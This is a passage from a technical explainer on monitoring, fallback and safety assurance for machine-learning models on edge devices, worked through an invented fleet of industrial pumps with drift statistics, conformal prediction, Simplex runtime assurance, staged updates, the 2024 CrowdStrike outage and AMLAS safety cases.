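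The standard correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With α = 0.05 / 10,000, the limit rises from 0.136 to 0.254, and the whole fleet produces no false alarm on at least 95% of days. The higher limit makes the test less sensitive. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.136 corresponds to a shift of 0.34 standard deviations, and a gap of 0.254 to a shift of 0.65. A shift of half a standard deviation would usually exceed the old limit but stay under the new one.

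Pooling pumps helps with both problems, since there are fewer tests and each sample fills up sooner. Suppose the fleet has five hardware versions with 2,000 pumps each:

| Group | Values in each sample | Time to collect them | Tests a day | Corrected limit | Equivalent shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pump | 200 | 200 days | 10,000 | 0.254 | 0.65 |
| One site | 200 | 4 days | 200 | 0.212 | 0.54 |
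| One hardware version | 2,000 | 1 day | 5 | 0.051 | 0.13 |

The hardware test could reveal within a day that an update had slightly changed the readings on 2,000 pumps, which testing any single pump would not show. Monitoring drone and satellite images involves the same trade-off between speed and sensitivity. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds that two common monitoring tools detect shifts more often when they use larger batches, and warns that slow detectors may have limited use on drones.

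Pumps differ from each other even when nothing is wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) separates shift between sites from shift over time, and the company similarly needs to separate differences between pumps from changes over time. It can subtract each pump's usual level and divide by its usual variation before pooling the data, so that it tests only for change.

Pooling hides changes in individual pumps. If one pump out of 50 goes completely wrong, the site's curve moves by at most 0.02, a tenth of the limit, so the checks on single readings still have to catch that pump.

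These limits also assume that readings are independent, but a hot week affects every pump on a site. The company should run the test on past records from healthy periods and raise the limit until false alarms are rare enough. Those records should cover a full year, or the test will raise false alarms when summer arrives.

### Harmless shifts and invisible failures

A shift in the inputs does not always make the model less accurate. For example, every pump runs warmer in summer, but a model that relies mostly on vibration may remain just as accurate.

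Concept drift, in which the right answer for the same readings changes, is more dangerous than a change in the readings alone. Suppose a supplier changes the material of a bearing, and the new bearings fail with a vibration pattern that used to be harmless. A test that compares only inputs may not detect the change.

Drift tests can barely detect rare failures. If the vibration of the fleet's 10 failing pumps changed so much that the network missed all of them, the fleet's curve would move by at most 10 / 10,000 = 0.001. Even the pooled hardware test has a limit of 0.05, which is 50 times higher.

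Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to flag only the shifts that do harm. Their method, D3M, trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one. A program draws many alternative sets of answers from that range and records how often each set disagrees with the network's normal answers:

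disagreement = largest share of changed answers among the alternative sets

Before deployment, the program measures how much the alternatives disagree on many batches of familiar data. In use, it raises an alarm if they disagree more on a new batch than on, say, 95% of the familiar ones. The reasoning is that if the alternatives still agree, the shift has probably not moved inputs to where the network's predictions are uncertain.

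D3M needs neither labels nor stored training data after deployment. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this makes it suitable for edge devices, which only have to run the network and draw samples. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) presents detectors that also work without labels and estimate whether retraining is worthwhile. In two wireless applications, they scored between 0.80 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that combines missed drifts and false alarms.

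These are good results, but they depend on assumptions about how the world changes. Nguyen and colleagues state theirs openly. If the inputs stay the same and only the right answers change, as with the new bearings, a fixed network will produce the same outputs and the same disagreement, so no method that uses only inputs and model outputs can detect the change.

### Unfamiliar readings, calibration and conformal prediction

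Drift tests need a batch of readings. For a single reading, the device can measure its distance from the training data and report "no result" if it is too far away. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of features lies from the average while allowing for how the features normally vary together:

distance² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the list of features, μ their average and Σ their covariance matrix. With 20 features, the calculation takes about 400 multiplications and 1 KB of memory. If the company sets the limit so that 0.1% of familiar healthy readings exceed it, about 10 pumps a day will wrongly report "no result".

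The method assumes that unfamiliar conditions change the chosen features, so it will miss a new liquid that alters vibration only at frequencies those features leave out. The network's confidence is a poor substitute for this check. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a network can be wrong at 100% confidence.

Distribution shift can also ruin the network's calibration, but the company can correct for one kind of shift with a formula. If failures become more common, but failing and healthy pumps each look the same as before, then

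new odds = old odds × (odds of failure in the fleet now / odds of failure in the training data)

A score *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). Suppose the failure rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3%. A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.43, which triple to 1.29, so the corrected score is 0.56. If the readings themselves have changed, for example because of a new sensor, this correction is wrong and the company needs labels to recalibrate.

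Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method, and its arithmetic is simple enough for a microcontroller. To use it, the company needs labelled recordings that the network was not trained on, such as those of the 59 failing and 3,000 healthy pumps from the requirements test.

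1. Sort the network's scores for the 59 failing pumps from highest to lowest. To cover 95% of failing pumps, take number (59 + 1) × 0.95 = 57 in the list. Suppose that score is 0.4.
2. Sort the scores for the 3,000 healthy pumps from lowest to highest. To cover 99.9% of them, take number 3,001 × 0.999, or 2,998 after rounding up. Suppose that score is 0.7.
3. For a new reading, include "failing" in the set if the score is at least 0.4, and "healthy" if it is at most 0.7.

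A score of 0.9 gives a set containing only "failing", and a score of 0.1 gives one containing only "healthy". A score of 0.5 gives a set containing both, so a person should check the pump. On average, at least 95% of failing pumps will have "failing" in their set, regardless of the network's design or how badly calibrated it is. With only 59 examples, an unlucky selection could lower the real figure to around 90%.

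Conformal prediction's guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means the new pump must be like one more random draw from the same population as the test pumps. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to express uncertainty in normal operation, but it offers poor protection when conditions change. The company still needs the other monitors to detect when the guarantee no longer holds.

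### When to pay for labels

The easiest labels to collect come from pumps that break down. If 10 pumps are failing on any day and each takes ten days to break down, about 30 start to fail each month. A network that catches 95% of failures in time will miss 1.5 a month on average. Suppose the company investigates whenever five or more pumps break down in a month without an alarm. If the network still catches 95%, this will happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the detection rate fell to 70%, the company would expect nine such breakdowns a month and would investigate in more than 90% of months.

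Factories have used limits like this for a century and call the method statistical process control. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to unlabelled data, for cases where the correct labels arrive too late. For the pumps, counting breakdowns is probably a better way to monitor missed failures than any drift test, although it works only after some pumps have broken.

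Sending technicians to inspect pumps gives earlier answers, but choosing the pumps at random wastes money. Even if the network missed every failure, only 0.1% of the pumps it classified as healthy would be failing. A random sample of 100 would include a failing pump less than 10% of the time, and the company would need about 3,000 inspections to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Suppose an inspection costs £100, and catching a failure early saves £5,000. Inspections pay for themselves if at least 2% of the inspected pumps are failing. The failure rate could easily be that high among pumps with the most unusual readings or the most disagreement between the two models. If 5 of the 100 most unusual pumps are failing, finding each failure costs £2,000, compared with £100,000 for random inspections. A few labels may also reveal a fault in the network that affects the whole fleet, which can make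 them worth more than the pumps they save.

*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) describes a similar strategy for software that recognises devices from their network traffic. A detector picks out traffic that no longer fits the known patterns, and only that traffic is labelled and used for retraining. Errors the detector overlooks therefore go unnoticed, so the company should also label some randomly chosen pumps, preferably ones that are due for servicing anyway. If every pump has one service a year, technicians open about 27 a day, which gives 3,000 labels in under four months at almost no extra cost. They must record each pump's condition before they repair it, or the label is lost.

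### How much monitoring happens in practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including research papers and the websites of monitoring tools. Only one dealt with edge devices. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live production. Only two monitored concept drift, the change that input tests can miss.

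These figures describe published material, not what companies do. The review left out methods with no sign of use by practitioners, and 39 of its sources are tool websites, whose owners have little reason to publish disappointing results. Still, a company will find almost no proof that a monitoring product works on small devices.

Research on very small devices has concentrated on how to retrain models. For their survey, *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*, Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found 12 works on concept drift. They call retraining the obvious response and explain in detail how to do it with little memory, but say much less about how a device would detect that it needs retraining.

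Many sources also claim that companies rarely monitor deployed models for drift. Boadu and colleagues attribute this claim to Mateo-Casalí and colleagues, who add that retraining is usually manual. The claim is plausible and fits the other evidence, but Boadu and colleagues give no figure, so it shouldn't be read as a measured rate.

The most frequently mentioned problem in Naveed and colleagues' review was finding the cause of an alarm. It appeared in 31 of the 94 sources, and few existing tools help with it.

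### Sensor fault, changed world or attack

No single reading can settle the cause, but the pattern across the fleet often narrows it down:

| Evidence | Sensor fault | Change in the world | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps affected | One, or many with the same batch of sensors | Usually a whole site | Whatever the attacker can reach, such as one pump or one gateway |
| Signals affected | Usually one | Several, in a way that makes physical sense | Any |
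| Timing | After a knock, a repair or a weak battery | After a new liquid, speed or season | Perhaps after an unexplained login or an opened case |
| Hash and authentication code | Correct | Correct | Possibly wrong |
| Separate sensor held against the pump | Disagrees with the pump's readings | Agrees | Disagrees if someone has altered the readings |

Suppose that 1% of pumps have a loose vibration sensor at any time, independently of each other. The chance that five or more of a site's 50 pumps have loose sensors is about 1 in 7,000. If vibration readings suddenly rise on five pumps at one site, a shared cause is much more likely, and the sensible first step is to call the site and ask about the liquid being pumped. If the five pumps are at different sites but have the same hardware version, the company should check the latest update or sensor batch instead.

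Sensor faults and attacks are the hardest problems to tell apart, because both can make the pump's readings disagree with those of a separate sensor. Replacing the pump's sensor helps, because if the new one gives the same wrong readings, the problem lies somewhere between the sensor and the cloud.

A replay attack needs a different test, since the replayed readings look normal. The operator can change the pump's speed at an unannounced time, just before the daily recording. The vibration frequencies will then shift in a live recording but not in a replayed one. An attacker who knows about the change and can simulate its effect would still pass, so the test is most useful when few people know the schedule.

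The company can test in advance whether its staff and tools can tell these causes apart. Naveed and colleagues recommend introducing faults on purpose and measuring how long the diagnosis takes and how often it is right. At one site, the company could loosen a sensor on one pump, install an outdated model on a second, and replay last month's messages from a third, without telling the staff on duty.

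## Fallback, repair and updates

When monitoring raises an alarm, the company often has to act before it knows the cause. Working out whether a pump has a loose sensor, a new liquid or an intruder can take days, and the pump may be failing in the meantime. These are the possible responses, from mildest to strongest:

| Response | What happens with the invented pump | When it makes sense | Drawback |
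|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The device reports "no result" | One bad recording | Nobody watches the pump that day |
| Use fewer sensors | The network runs with one temperature replaced by its average | One known faulty sensor, and a network trained to cope without it | Some loss of accuracy |
| Switch to a simple rule | The device raises an alarm above a fixed temperature | A doubtful model but working thermometers | Misses failures that show up only as vibration |
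| Hand over to a person | A technician inspects the pump | The simple rule is too weak for this pump | Slow and expensive |
| Stop safely | An operator shuts the pump down | A breakdown would be worse than a stoppage | Stopping can be dangerous, for example if the pump cools a reactor |
| Isolate the device | The server revokes its credentials and ignores its messages | A suspected intruder | The company loses the readings too |

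The strongest response isn't always the safest. A delivery robot can stop where it is, but most aeroplanes can't stop in flight, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) suggests that they fly a safe circular path instead. Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready to take over, and neither driver was ready in the two BlueCruise crashes.

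A fallback that works for one pump, such as inspection by a technician, may be impractical for the whole fleet. If a pump shows signs of failure for ten days before it breaks down, technicians would have to visit 1,000 pumps a day to reach all 10,000 in time. At £100 per inspection, one round would cost £1 million. To prepare for a bad update, the company therefore needs the simple temperature rule on every pump and a quick way to restore the old model.

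### A simple controller behind the learned one

Unlike the pump monitor, which only reports problems, a model that steers a robot can do harm before anyone reads an alarm. Runtime assurance therefore checks the learned controller's actions while the machine runs. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a decision module monitors the machine and switches to a simpler backup controller when necessary. Engineers verify only the backup and the decision module. Because the safety proof does not depend on how the learned controller behaves, they can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

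*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup in Simplex only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, not do the same job. A robot's backup could brake, even if the parcel then arrives late.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a system of this kind on F-16 fighter jets, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The backup system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

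The switching condition has to guarantee that the backup can still keep the machine safe after the learned controller's next action. It is not enough for the machine to be safe now. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at a steady speed *v*, can brake at a rate *a*, and checks its position every *T* seconds. It must brake now if

distance to the wall − *vT* < *v*² / (2*a*)

The left side is the distance that will remain at the next check, and the right side is the stopping distance. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. If it checks every half second, it can continue at 3 metres from the wall, because it will have exactly 2 metres left at the next check. At 2 metres it must brake. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of shrinking the set of recoverable states by the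 furthest the machine can move in one time step.

Verifying the backup in advance can be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification. The machine accepts a new backup plan only if the plan passes the check, and otherwise keeps the last plan that passed. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the backup, but the device must finish the checks on time, which is difficult on a small processor.

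### From the proof to a real robot

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the sensor readings and the physical model. If a spoofed sensor reports that the wall is 5 metres further away than it is, the formula will give the wrong answer.

The physical model caused problems in tests by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated in advance the positions and headings from which each of two backup controllers could recover. This took about 100 minutes of computing per controller. They then reversed the main controller's steering to test whether the backup would take over soon enough.

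In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step ahead (0.05 seconds) was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. The real robot was very different:

| How far ahead the decision module looked | Largest error, wide-range backup | Largest error, high-speed backup | Largest error, switching between both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
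| 0.25 s | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the motors. A longer lookahead made up for them, but Jäger and colleagues chose it by experiment, so the original proof doesn't cover the robot as it actually drives. A heavier load or wet pavement would need new tests.

The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle. These times are encouraging, although the robot had an Intel i7 processor, which is far more powerful than a microcontroller.

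### False switches and rapid switching

A decision module can also take control unnecessarily. On the real robot, one false switch happened when the navigation software recalculated the path and the path's curvature appeared to jump. Jäger and colleagues estimated the curvature from nearby points on the path. Using few points made the estimate sensitive to noise and caused false switches, but using many could hide a sharp bend.

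Unnecessary switches to a fallback can lead people to turn the protection off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots disable the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They considered an intervention acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could avoid the ground.

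Chatter, or rapid switching between the learned controller and its backup, occurs when the same limit triggers the switch in both directions. The backup brings the machine just inside the limit, the learned controller takes over and pushes it out again, and the cycle repeats. This can wear out motors and interrupt other equipment.

A pump monitor can also switch back and forth between modes. Suppose the device switches to the temperature rule when a recording's distance from the training data exceeds 10. A new liquid moves the average distance to exactly 10, with independent daily noise of 0.5. The distance lands on either side of the limit at random, so the device changes mode about 15 times a month. If the device returns to the network only when the distance falls below 8, noise alone will cause it to return about once in 30,000 days.

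Engineers call this gap between the two limits hysteresis. Changing its size made no consistent difference in Jäger and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that the robot already returned control only when it was close to the path, well inside the region from which the backup could recover.

Another option is to stay with the backup until a separate condition is met, such as a technician's approval. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently. The paper's version can switch back to the learned controller, which it retrains after an unsafe proposal. Retraining may make later switches to the backup rarer, but the controller is then no longer the one that engineers tested.

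### Should the model change itself?

Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI*, argue that an edge device has to adapt to stay useful. Because its resources and data change over time, a fixed configuration must eventually exceed its limits on time, energy or communication, or become less accurate and worse calibrated. For example, a camera's model might take 80 milliseconds per image on a cool chip and 120 on a hot one. If the limit is 100 milliseconds, the hot device has to do less computation or miss the deadline. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, describe this kind of slowdown in small fanless computers that process continuous video.

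Pittorino and Roveri add that much of the risk comes in short periods, such as when the light is poor or the connection is lost. This is their best argument against relying on engineers to fix everything, because nobody can retrain, test and send out a new model before such a period ends.

However, their position paper contains no experiments and defines adaptation very broadly, to include using fewer bits, sending work to another computer and falling back to a rule, all of which a company can test before release. They also accept that a fixed model may be adequate for a short time or in a tightly controlled setting. Few engineers would object to adaptation in this sense. The dispute is about whether a device should change its model's parameters when nobody can check the result.

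The main objection is that such a change invalidates the tests. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning on microcontrollers and notes that nobody can validate these systems before deployment. If every pump adapted, the company would have 10,000 different models, none of which had passed the release test. The hash in the daily message would also differ on every pump, so it could no longer reveal tampering.

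A model can also forget what it learned earlier. After months of training on healthy recordings, the pump's network might no longer recognise a failing bearing. A model can learn from bad data too, whether from a loose sensor or an attacker.

Pittorino and Roveri acknowledge most of these dangers. They warn that a model learning from its own answers can reinforce its mistakes, and they list how to decide, without labels, whether to keep or undo a change as an open research problem. A self-training pump would have to make this decision, so I think the objectors are more persuasive about pumps, where conditions usually change slowly enough for a tested central update. The case for adaptation is stronger for a moving camera, because the light can change in seconds.

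### Small changes on small devices

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use, without labels. Many image networks contain layers that rescale each internal channel, and a common method updates the means and spreads in those layers using recent images. Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) point out in *FORGE* that this fails on microcontrollers, because converting the model for the device merges those layers into others to save computation. On badly corrupted photographs, the method improved accuracy by 20.1 percentage points before the merge but did not improve it afterwards.

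FORGE stores each channel's original mean and standard deviation before the merge. In use, it keeps running estimates of the recent values and corrects the channel:

corrected output = original mean + original spread × (output − recent mean) / recent spread

The correction raised the average accuracy of an 8-bit model from 50.4% to 71.3%. A method that retrains part of the network gained 24.9 points, but it can't run on the deployed model. On a real microcontroller, the correction took 21.9 milliseconds and added 6.8% to the energy of an inference. Correcting only 3 of 21 layers gave 93% of the benefit.

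These are good results for blurred or noisy images, but the same method could hide a failing pump. Suppose a device corrects for changes in average vibration, using a running average that gives each new day a weight of 10%. Over 100 days, a worn bearing raises the vibration steadily from 1 unit to 2. The running average reaches 1.91, so the device subtracts 0.91 and the network receives only 1.09. Limiting the total correction to 0.2 units would leave the network with 1.8, which it is much more likely to recognise as a fault.

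More powerful methods need more memory and can be less reliable. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested several such methods under realistic device limits. The one that was usually the most accurate failed when it had to adapt to a varied set of changes, and it used a lot of memory on real devices.

*TinyUDE* (2026) lists ways to update a model on a microcontroller without fully retraining it, such as freezing the main parameters and training only small added modules, or updating a few chosen layers within 256 KB of memory. For the pumps, the company could keep any added modules in a separate small file. The hash of the main model would then stay the same, and deleting the file would restore the tested version.

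The company can also approve changes in advance. It could test one set of parameters for water and another for syrup, then let a technician or a simple rule choose between them. A pump that differs from the others only because of its mounting may need just one adjustment. A technician could recalibrate it at installation, run the stored test inputs and freeze the result.

### Releasing an update in stages

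Even a well-tested update can fail on some devices, so the company should try it on a small random sample first. If the update breaks 1% of pumps, a trial on 300 has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it breaks 0.1%, the chance is only 26%.

Trial devices are seldom a random sample. Companies tend to choose their own equipment, nearby sites and customers who volunteer, which probably have newer hardware and better connections than average. Choosing whole sites also makes a trial much less likely to catch a fault that affects only a few sites. Suppose the update breaks 100 pumps, all at two of the 200 sites, because those two have an old type of sensor. A trial at six random sites covers 300 pumps but has only a 6% chance of including either of the two. The company should instead spread the trial across hardware versions, sensor batches and sites, including some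 with poor radio links.

Someone also has to notice the failure. If 2% of pumps miss a message on a normal day, six of the 300 will be silent anyway, so one more won't stand out. Three missed messages in a row are much better evidence of a failure, unless a gateway is down. The health checks should also cover restarts, battery voltage and false alarms. Over two weeks, 300 pumps should produce about four false alarms at the permitted daily rate of 0.1%, and about 42 if the new model has raised it to 1%. The trial provides almost no evidence about missed failures, because the 300 pumps include a failing one on only about a quarter of days.

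If the checks pass, the company can extend the release to 2,000 pumps and then to the rest, pausing after each stage. If they fail, the release should stop automatically.

A pump broken by an update may be unable to receive commands, so it has to undo the update itself. It keeps the old version in spare memory and returns to it after, say, three failed starts. This conflicts with the protection against old versions described earlier, in which the pump raises its stored version number as soon as the new model passes two test inputs, because the pump would then reject the old version. The pump should raise the number only after the new version has run properly for a week. Until then, an attacker could reinstall the previous version but nothing older.

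A gateway that has been offline for a month may still hold an update that the company withdrew three weeks ago, so it should download the current list of approved versions before passing any update to a pump. A pump that has been offline should go straight to the latest version, so the release test has to include upgrades from older versions.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate reported by GeekWire. The fault was in a content file, which lists patterns of suspicious behaviour for CrowdStrike's software to look for. The software also contains AI models, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that this content is separate from them.

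The error had been there since February. A new type of content had 21 fields, but the code on the computers supplied only 20 values. The tests didn't reveal this because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. Four earlier releases of this type had worked for the same reason.

One of the new entries in July contained a specific pattern for field 21. The validation program approved the file because it assumed 21 values would be available. On customers' computers, the software tried to read the 21st value, which was beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

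CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files skipped these stages. The company withdrew the faulty content file after 78 minutes, and computers that were offline throughout that time were unaffected.

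A trial would almost certainly have caught this fault, because even a few ordinary Windows machines with the current software would probably have crashed within minutes. The pump company should release changes to its settings in stages, just as it should a new model, because a file that changes only the alarm threshold can silence alarms across the whole fleet.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start each one in safe mode and delete the file, usually by hand (TechRadar, *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*). It took until 29 July for the number of Windows machines online to return to about 99% of its usual level.

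CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of fields and tests that use a specific pattern in every field. It now releases content files in stages, pausing after each stage and rolling back if problems appear. It also fixed the code that read past the end of the list. For the pumps, the program that restores the old version must be able to start without reading any file that an update can change. Otherwise a bad file could stop that program too, and a technician would have to visit every pump.

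## Showing that a deployment is fit for use

Even if the pump monitor passes its tests and has a working fallback, the company has to decide whether the monitor is good enough to rely on. An assurance case sets out the reasons, with a claim about the system, evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain in *Safety Cases*.

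### A short case for the pump monitor

The main claim has to name a version, a use and the conditions. For the invented pumps, it could be: "Version 8 of the monitor is acceptable for choosing which pumps technicians inspect, provided the pumps move water at approved speeds and their breakdown cannot injure anyone." The last condition excludes the pump that cools a chemical reactor, which would need its own, stricter case.

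The argument is that a wrong score can come from bad data, a weak model, a faulty conversion or an attack. If the company has dealt with each of these, and monitoring and the fallback limit the harm from the remaining errors, the monitor is acceptable. This gives five supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The data are fit for this use | Comparisons with reference sensors, and a record of the liquids, pump types and labels in the training data | Faults that nobody noticed in the training data |
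| The model works, even with faulty sensors | The tests on 59 failing pumps of each type and 3,000 healthy ones, and the fault tests | Combinations of faults that nobody tried |
| The device agrees with the reference model | Counts of changed answers on every hardware generation, all within the error limits | Chips that behave differently when hot or old |
| The company has considered the likely attacks | A list of what each attacker can reach, with a test of each defence | Attackers who are not on the list |
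| Monitoring and fallback work | A timed order to stop using the model, with some pumps offline, and a diagnosis exercise with hidden faults | Staff who respond more slowly when they are not expecting a test |

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, suggests splitting the data claim into separate claims that the data are relevant to the application, trustworthy, and sufficient to cover the conditions of use. A certificate showing that the company follows ISO/IEC 5259 would help support the claim that the data are trustworthy, but it would not show that the recordings include enough failing pumps.

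### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a template argument that the developers fill in with their own evidence. For the pumps, the stages would be:

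1. Scope: decide which safety requirements the neural network has to meet and which belong to the technicians or other equipment.
2. Requirements: turn "find failing pumps early" into measurable limits on errors, including errors under difficult conditions.
3. Data: specify what the recordings must cover, then collect separate sets for training, internal tests and final verification.
4. Learning: train the model and record why the engineers chose that type of model and those settings.
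5. Verification: have people outside the development team test it on recordings that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: install it on the device, test the whole system and monitor whether the original assumptions still hold.

Developers may have to return to an earlier stage when they find a problem. If verification shows that the model fails on fast pumps, they may need to collect more recordings of fast pumps or narrow their claim.

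*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. That amount of work is reasonable for a car that brakes by itself. For a monitor that only recommends inspections on farms, the company could keep the six stages but write much less at each.

The 2021 guidance required developers to show that their test platform represented the real one, but did not develop that part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) improves this part of the method, which matters for edge devices, with an example in which the conversion software quantises a road-sign detector. The developers then have to rerun the verification on the deployment hardware.

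One criticism of AMLAS is that it covers only the machine learning component. The network could meet every requirement while nobody reads its alarms. Paterson and colleagues agree that safety depends on the whole system and say that AMLAS needs to be combined with wider standards. They describe a prostate-cancer system whose model could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The design analysis had missed this hazard, and deployment revealed it.

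AMLAS also focuses mainly on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

A more serious weakness is that some of the hardest questions are still open. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics, justify the data requirements, and check that the evidence stays valid during use. Ojha likewise lists certification of data and models as a research problem for the National Edge AI Hub. AMLAS therefore gives the pump company a good list of questions, but the company can't use it to work out how many syrup recordings would be enough.

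### How an assessor attacks the case

People who build a case for their own product tend to look for evidence that supports it. Assessors counter this by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a drone can "safely fly in current wind conditions", where the defeater is that the wind may be rougher higher up. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic search for defeaters and discusses writing a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false.

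A counter-case for the pumps could start with untested conditions. The main claim covers only pumps that move water, so the assessor asks what the pumps actually move. Suppose 5% of them have switched to syrup, and the network wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy water pumps a day but 2% of healthy syrup pumps. The rate across the fleet is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

This is almost twice the limit, even though every test result in the case is correct. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also weights test results in proportion to how often each condition occurs in use.

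Next, the assessor compares the hash of the tested model file with the hash in the pumps' daily messages. If the engineers tested the original 32-bit model but the pumps run the 8-bit version, the company has to repeat the tests, which may delay the release.

The assessor can also pick 50 old alarms and ask what happened after each one. If the network catches 95% of failing pumps but technicians reach only 80% of those in time, the company prevents 76% of breakdowns at best. A better network would raise this figure to no more than 80%, so hiring another technician might prevent more breakdowns.

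Backups need the same scrutiny. Suppose the network misses 5% of failing pumps and the simple temperature rule misses 30%. If the two fail independently, both miss only 1.5%. But a faulty thermometer could mislead both at once. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends using bounds when nobody has measured the overlap:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

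Here *a* and *b* are the two failure rates, so the chance that both miss a failing pump is between 0 and 5%. In the worst case, the temperature rule catches none of the failures the network misses.

There is no obvious point at which to stop looking for defeaters, a problem practitioners raised in interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). A practical compromise for the pumps would be to search for a fixed number of days, starting with whatever could cause the most harm.

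The company should also record the objections it rejects, so that the next assessor doesn't have to investigate them from scratch. Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for such records from 46 papers. The criteria cover who raised the objection, which version it concerned, why the team accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains and what would lead the team to reconsider its decision.

A case often has to be reopened. Adelard warns that any change to the training inputs, even the order of the data, is likely to require complete revalidation of the model. It considers it usually infeasible to justify a device that keeps learning in use. Changes in a device's surroundings can also invalidate old evidence. The company monitoring the pumps could therefore decide in advance that the case lapses at any site where more than, say, 2% of pumps report unfamiliar readings. According to Nirujan and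 colleagues, existing tools rarely connect monitoring to compliance evidence in this way.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

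The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. According to *R-BED*, showing a failure rate below 10% takes exactly 29 clean trials, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 / *n*, so the company would need about 474,000 trials in total.

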